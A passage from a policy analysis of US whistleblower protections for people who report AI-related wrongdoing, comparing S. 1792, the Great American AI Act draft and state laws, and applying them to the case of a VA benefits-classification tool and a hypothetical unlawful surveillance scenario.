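S. 1792 would prevent an employer from using a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had already made a protected report. But a worker who has not yet reported anything may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may not be able to afford the lawsuit to prove it. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission addressed this problem with Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the commission, even if nobody has tried to make one. Sayidali and colleagues say the commission brought a record number of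 cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

A similar rule for AI would help vendor staff with the confidentiality agreements their employers make them sign. It would not cover agreements that agencies write, such as the NSA documents that an inspector general found had no whistleblower paragraph. Congress would need to address those separately, because an engineer who has signed two confidentiality agreements will probably obey the stricter one.

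Companies rely on unpaid outside researchers to find faults in their models, but can end that work by closing a researcher's account. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to close an account, but worry that a laboratory could use the same terms to remove someone who found something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom an employer gives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. A professor who tested an agency's fraud detector without pay would benefit from this only if the vendor, not the agency, had granted the access, because the bill does not bind the agency.

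Whether back pay includes equity matters most to AI developers' staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. If an engineer earning that amount, half of it in equity, lost a year's work and a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to about $557,000, just enough to replace the year's full pay. An engineer with several years of unvested shares could lose much more, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Naming equity in the bill would settle whether it counts, but would do less for maintenance staff at a consulting firm that pays them mainly in cash.

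Many foreign workers at AI companies face another threat because their visas depend on their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work for up to two years at a time while a case is pending. The Department of Homeland Security would decide who qualifies, which is reasonable when the wrongdoer is a company. But someone who had accused the administration of misusing AI would be asking that administration for permission to stay in the country.

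Employers can fairly object that S. 1792 is too broad. So many businesses now use AI that a large share of ordinary offences could be "related to" its use. An accountant who reported tax fraud might claim the bill's protection because a colleague had used a chatbot to prepare the false return. The business groups that opposed wider protection in California argued for keeping the clear test of whether someone broke the law. The first half of the bill's definition of an AI violation largely does this, since it requires a reasonable belief that someone broke federal law. Their argument is stronger against the second half, where neither "appropriately" nor "respond" has a settled meaning. Removing those words, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would help both employers and workers know what the law covers.

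### The attempt to use the defence bill

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's printed text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* publicised a June 2025 letter of support signed by 22 groups, including Encode AI and the Government Accountability Project. A year later the bill had not become law, so Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried to attach its protections to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of that act every year, so members often try to add measures that might not get a vote alone.

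They submitted their proposal, amendment 6115, on 24 June 2026. According to the record on govinfo, it was one of more than 200 amendments senators submitted to the defence bill that day, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". Senators had neither adopted nor rejected it, and could call it up later. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792. They credit it with extending protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

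The amendment then stalled for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government, reported that by 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, and that the Senate might do so using only the bill its committee had written. That bill does not include amendments still waiting for a floor vote. Negotiators can still add one if the leaders of both chambers agree, but its sponsors cannot force a vote on it.

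Grassley's and Obernolte's separate bills were still pending in late summer, as Smulison notes in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center. Any of these measures that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The Great American AI Act and state law

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 113 would forbid AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

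| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whose workers | Those of almost any private firm | Those of AI companies |
| Breaches a worker could report | Any federal law, if the breach relates to developing, deploying or using AI | Federal AI law |
| A danger that breaks no law | Included, if nobody has responded appropriately | Not among the subjects in the summary |
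| Back pay | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Effect on state laws | None | Overrides laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years |
| Form | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

Whether a bill covers violations of "federal law" or only of "federal AI law" would determine whether it protects many reports about government. Officials who illegally track a journalist break surveillance or privacy laws, most of which apply whether or not the officials use AI. S. 1792 could protect a vendor's engineer who reported this, but a rule confined to AI law probably would not. It is also uncertain whether a firm such as Deloitte, which maintains a system built on someone else's model, would count as an AI company.

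The draft would, however, add federal AI requirements that developers could violate. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California, and hire a licensed outside organisation to check that they did. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. An accountant who learned that a large developer had skipped a promised test could report it as a federal offence. These duties cover catastrophic risks from models, but not how agencies use the models.

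A less prominent clause covers contractors, consultants and temporary fellows who do AI work for an agency. Before the work began, both that person and the agency's head would have to certify that the job did not include "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only officials may make. This could discourage agencies from quietly handing such decisions to vendor staff. The clause would not give an engineer who saw that happening a new place to report it, though a false certification might itself be a violation worth reporting.

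The draft's most contested feature is preemption, by which a federal law displaces state ones. It would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but only until three years after enactment. It would not override generally applicable laws or laws on how people use or deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whistleblower groups had already opposed federal preemption in a December 2025 letter that also supported S. 1792.

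The effect on whistleblowers would depend on how each state wrote its protections. The draft would probably displace SB 53's safety duties because they are aimed at developers. It might also displace the Act's special protection for covered employees, which applies only to staff of frontier developers. California could argue that this protection regulates employment, not the development of models. If it did not survive, a safety researcher in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that broke no law, without gaining an equivalent right under section 113.

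New York's researchers would be safer, because the state's general labour law protects them, and the draft would leave that law in place. The draft would also keep section 1102.5, California's ordinary whistleblower law, so an engineer in San Francisco who saw officials illegally tracking a journalist could still report them under that section.

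## How would the same report fare under each law?

In 2021 Babatunde Oguntade told the Department of Veterans Affairs that its AI tool was slowing disability claims, and the department removed him from his job. Because he was a government employee, he could appeal under the Whistleblower Protection Act. A federal appeals court revived his case in September 2026. A vendor's engineer who made the same report would have to rely on other laws, and a self-employed tester might have no protection.

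### A tool meant to save days

Veterans describe their conditions in their own words, and somebody has to match each description to an official category, such as tinnitus for "ringing in the ear", before the claim can proceed. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which brings technology experts into agencies for a limited time, sent the department a data scientist who built software to do the matching. According to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Using machine learning to deliver veterans’ benefits faster*, the software processed more than 400,000 claims without human help and saved $1.5 million in labour. A department official told Federal News Network that the number of successfully automated claims tripled almost overnight.

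Oguntade joined the department as a fellow in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for decisions. The department expected the tool, CAAPI, to save three to five days per claim. Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* that Oguntade tested it and found that it was making wrong predictions. In March 2021 he warned his supervisor that the data did not support the promised gains. He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

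A tool that automates more claims can still delay them, because opening a claim is only the first step. In the General Services Administration's web post *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), Oguntade, a specialist in process engineering and machine learning, reported that the software opened claims about five hours sooner than staff did by hand. But those claims took an average of 88.2 days from arrival to decision, compared with 83 days for the others. He estimated that opening every claim instantly would save only about 2.6 days, less than the department had expected from the tool.

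Nobody had assigned the claims to the two groups at random, so this was not a controlled experiment. The software's claims listed an average of nine conditions, compared with 11 for the other group, so they should if anything have been quicker to decide. Oguntade was cautious about the cause and suggested "possible operational inefficiencies". He was not hostile to automation, as he was working on a more ambitious AI system that would predict the final decision directly from the veteran's application.

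In April 2021 Oguntade published a blog post about the problems, with the department's approval. The department then released a new version of the tool with the same classifier, the part that made the predictions. He took his concerns to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because its model "likely does not reduce" waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract. The department, which had rated his performance "Fully Successful", removed him on 7 July.

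### Five years to reach a hearing

The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed Oguntade's appeal without considering whether the department had punished him for his report. To get a hearing, an employee must first go to the Office of Special Counsel and then make a "non-frivolous allegation" of reprisal for a protected disclosure. That means "an assertion that, if proven, could establish the matter at issue", a definition the Federal Circuit quoted in *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025).

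On 22 September 2026, in *Oguntade v. MSPB*, the same court ruled that he had met this standard. It found his disclosures "detailed and facially well-supported". The department handles more than 1.5 million claims a year, and the court thought using an unmodified tool on live claims could plausibly be a serious error "not debatable among reasonable people". That would make it gross mismanagement, one of the kinds of wrongdoing an official may report. A concurring opinion warned against discouraging experiments that might reduce the backlog, but added that the department seemed to have ignored reasonable attempts to raise concerns.

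Detailed evidence probably helped Oguntade. He had measured the effect of a specific tool, which is much easier to connect to a serious error than a general complaint about how an office works. The Kulkarnis, who also worked for the department, had made more general allegations, including gross mismanagement, incompetent colleagues and an unsympathetic approach to veterans' claims. The Federal Circuit (2025) had upheld the dismissal of their appeals in December 2025.

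The court did not decide whether the department had removed him because of his report. He still has to show that the report contributed to his removal, and the department can try to prove that it would have removed him anyway. Agencies sometimes succeed, as the Justice Department did in a case summarised in the MSPB's *Case Report for September 5, 2025* (2025). Oguntade's good rating makes poor performance a weak explanation, but fellowships are temporary, so the department may argue that it had no further need for him.

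He won the right to a hearing more than five years after losing his job. In July, Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* that new rules would move several kinds of officials' appeals from the board to the Office of Personnel Management, which is part of the executive branch. Whistleblowers' reprisal appeals will probably stay with the board because they have their own basis in statute.

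### The same findings from another job

The department built Oguntade's tool itself, but it has since used a contractor for similar work. Aquia Nava II, a joint venture of two private firms, helped the department develop a newer classifier that looks up known terms first and uses machine learning for the rest. Nava's *Accelerating disability benefits for Veterans with AI-powered claim classification* (2026) reports that the share of conditions classified automatically rose from 74 to 100 percent, and that this saves staff about 4,131 hours a year.

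Those figures describe only the start of a claim, where the old tool also appeared to do well. Oguntade discovered the delay because the department gave him records that followed each claim to a decision. There is no evidence that the new classifier causes delays, but a contractor's engineer would need similar records to check. An engineer who saw only the classifier's output could report wrong predictions but not longer waits for veterans. Officials who process the claims may notice other faults. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some department employees had found claims technology producing incorrect information, according to *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026).

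The table assumes that a firm built the tool under a federal contract and that the reporter has the same evidence as Oguntade. The "contractor bill" is the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, and the "AI bill" is S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Job | Law that applies now | Does a slow claims tool qualify? | Protected recipients | Remedy | What the bills would change |
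|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government fellow, as in the real case | Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, as alleged: gross mismanagement | Almost anyone, including the public, unless secrecy rules forbid it | The Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board | Nothing |
| Employee of the firm that built the tool | General contractor law | Probably, as gross mismanagement of the contract | Inspector general, Congress, GAO, the department's contract managers, the firm's misconduct staff, among others | An order from the department's head, or a federal lawsuit with a jury | Contractor bill: no excuse for reprisals that officials order, no forced arbitration. AI bill: doubtful |
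| The firm's independent contractor | Probably none, except the False Claims Act | Only if the firm defrauded the government | Doubtful, but lawful efforts to stop the fraud count | For fraud reports, a federal lawsuit and double back pay | Contractor bill: would cover the person and the subject. AI bill: would cover the person, but the subject is doubtful |
| Safety researcher at a California developer whose model the tool uses | General contractor law if the developer is a contractor or subcontractor; doubtful if it only licenses the model | Probably under the contractor law. Not under SB 53. Under section 1102.5, only if someone broke the law | As for the firm's employee; section 1102.5 also allows reports to state agencies | As for the firm's employee; a state lawsuit under section 1102.5 | As for the firm's employee |

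If Oguntade had worked for the firm, most of what he did would have been riskier. He began by telling his supervisor, but a contractor's employee is protected for doing that only if the supervisor is responsible for dealing with misconduct. The department's chief technology officer would count as a permitted recipient only if he or she helped manage the contract. The contractor law would not have protected the blog post, even though the department approved it. An engineer at the firm would have been safer sending the 716,000-claim analysis to the department's inspector general.

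In the real case, the board can examine whether an official's recommendation to end his contract was a reprisal. If the same official directed a firm to remove its engineer, the firm might rely on the exception for official orders. The contractor bill would remove that exception, which is probably the most useful change in any of the pending bills for someone who reports a failing benefits tool.

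A contractor's employee might still reach a judge sooner. Suppose a contractor had dismissed Oguntade on 7 July 2021 and he had complained that day. If the agency had not ruled, he could have sued after 2 February 2022, without needing the Merit Systems Protection Board to agree that he deserved a hearing. That date is more than four and a half years before the appeals court revived his real case. But a judge could have dismissed the lawsuit early, and appeals might have taken years.

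### The independent contractor and the safety researcher

The firm's independent contractor would have to show fraud, for example that the firm billed for a tool it said would save three to five days while the firm's own tests showed the opposite. But if the contractor had warned the department in March and the department kept paying, the firm would have a strong defence. Warning the department could therefore weaken a later fraud case, though it might still support a reprisal claim.

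The False Claims Act at least gives vendor staff an option that federal employees lack. Erik Sargent, who worked for the Department of Veterans Affairs' health system in Maine, said it had retaliated against him for reporting fraudulent overtime. In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue under the Act, because Congress had not allowed federal employees to bring retaliation claims under it against the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *VA Employee’s Whistleblower Reprisal Claim Barred by Immunity* (2026). A contractor's employee who suffered retaliation for reporting the same fraud could sue the firm.

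A special state law for AI gives the safety researcher little protection. A tool that adds five days to a benefits claim falls far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, and section 1102.5 doesn't help if the tool is slow but legal. The researcher's best protection is the general contractor law, so it is worth checking before reporting whether the employer holds a government contract or subcontract.

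### An AI bill that might not cover the AI case

The AI bill is also a poor fit for Oguntade's report, because it leaves out gross mismanagement, the ground on which he won his appeal. A vendor's engineer with the same evidence would have to argue that the delays broke a federal rule or endangered veterans' health.

A different fault in the same kind of system could make the argument about danger much stronger. The department marks claims as urgent when veterans say they are homeless. If a tool kept dropping that mark, an engineer could more easily show that the delay put particular people at risk. The bill also requires a failure to respond, and using the tool again without fixing its classifier would look like one. But in the case Oguntade reported, the harm was mainly waiting and wasted effort, spread across hundreds of thousands of claims.

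Congress could close this gap by adding gross mismanagement and gross waste to the bill, since the laws for officials and contractors already cover both. Employers might object that almost any failed software project could then become a whistleblower case. But the Kulkarnis' appeals suggest that the word "gross" excludes many complaints, and the standard in Oguntade's case requires an error that reasonable people would not debate. A project that was a reasonable risk when it began should not qualify.

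### Unlawful surveillance on a classified network

Now suppose the tool works perfectly and an NSA office uses it on a classified network to follow a journalist without legal authority. Each of the four people has seen the searches and reasonably believes they are illegal.

| Job | Law that applies now | Does the subject qualify? | Protected recipients | Remedy | What the bills would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
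| NSA employee | Intelligence reprisal law, enforced through the PPD-19 process | Yes | Supervisors, the inspector general, the intelligence committees, among others | A recommendation that the agency's head may reject; no court | Nothing |
| Employee of the firm that built the tool | The 2018 law for intelligence contractors' staff | Yes | The same, if the disclosure is lawful | Whatever process the president provides; no court | Jury trial under the Senate's contractor bill or the AI bill, but not the House's contractor bill |
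| The firm's independent contractor | Doubtful, probably none | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably none | The Senate's contractor bill and the AI bill would cover the person |
| Safety researcher at a California developer | The 2018 law if the developer is an NSA contractor or subcontractor; otherwise doubtful | Yes under the 2018 law and section 1102.5; not under SB 53 | As for the firm's employee; state officials only for unclassified information | No court under the 2018 law; a state lawsuit is possible but doubtful | As for the firm's employee |

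An official and a contractor's employee are in almost the same position here. Both may report the surveillance, neither can take an ordinary reprisal case to court, and both depend on an agency they have accused. Compared with the benefits case, they mainly lose an independent decision on the punishment.

If an army office outside the intelligence community ran the same searches instead, the Whistleblower Protection Act would cover its own employee and the defence contractor law would cover the firm's employee. The independent contractor would probably still have no protection.

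Of the four, the independent contractor has the most to gain from the bills. The AI bill would let the contractor complain to the Labor Department about the firm and eventually ask for a jury trial, but it would not restrain the NSA.

The AI bill suits this case much better than it suited the slow claims tool, because the surveillance breaks federal law. Oddly, though, if a contractor's engineer and an NSA official reported the same searches and both lost their jobs, only the engineer could ask for a jury under the bill. Congress might reasonably decide that the official should have that right too.

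Neither bill would change the rulings that keep judges from reviewing security clearance decisions, so the new right to a jury trial would be least useful to people whose jobs require a clearance.
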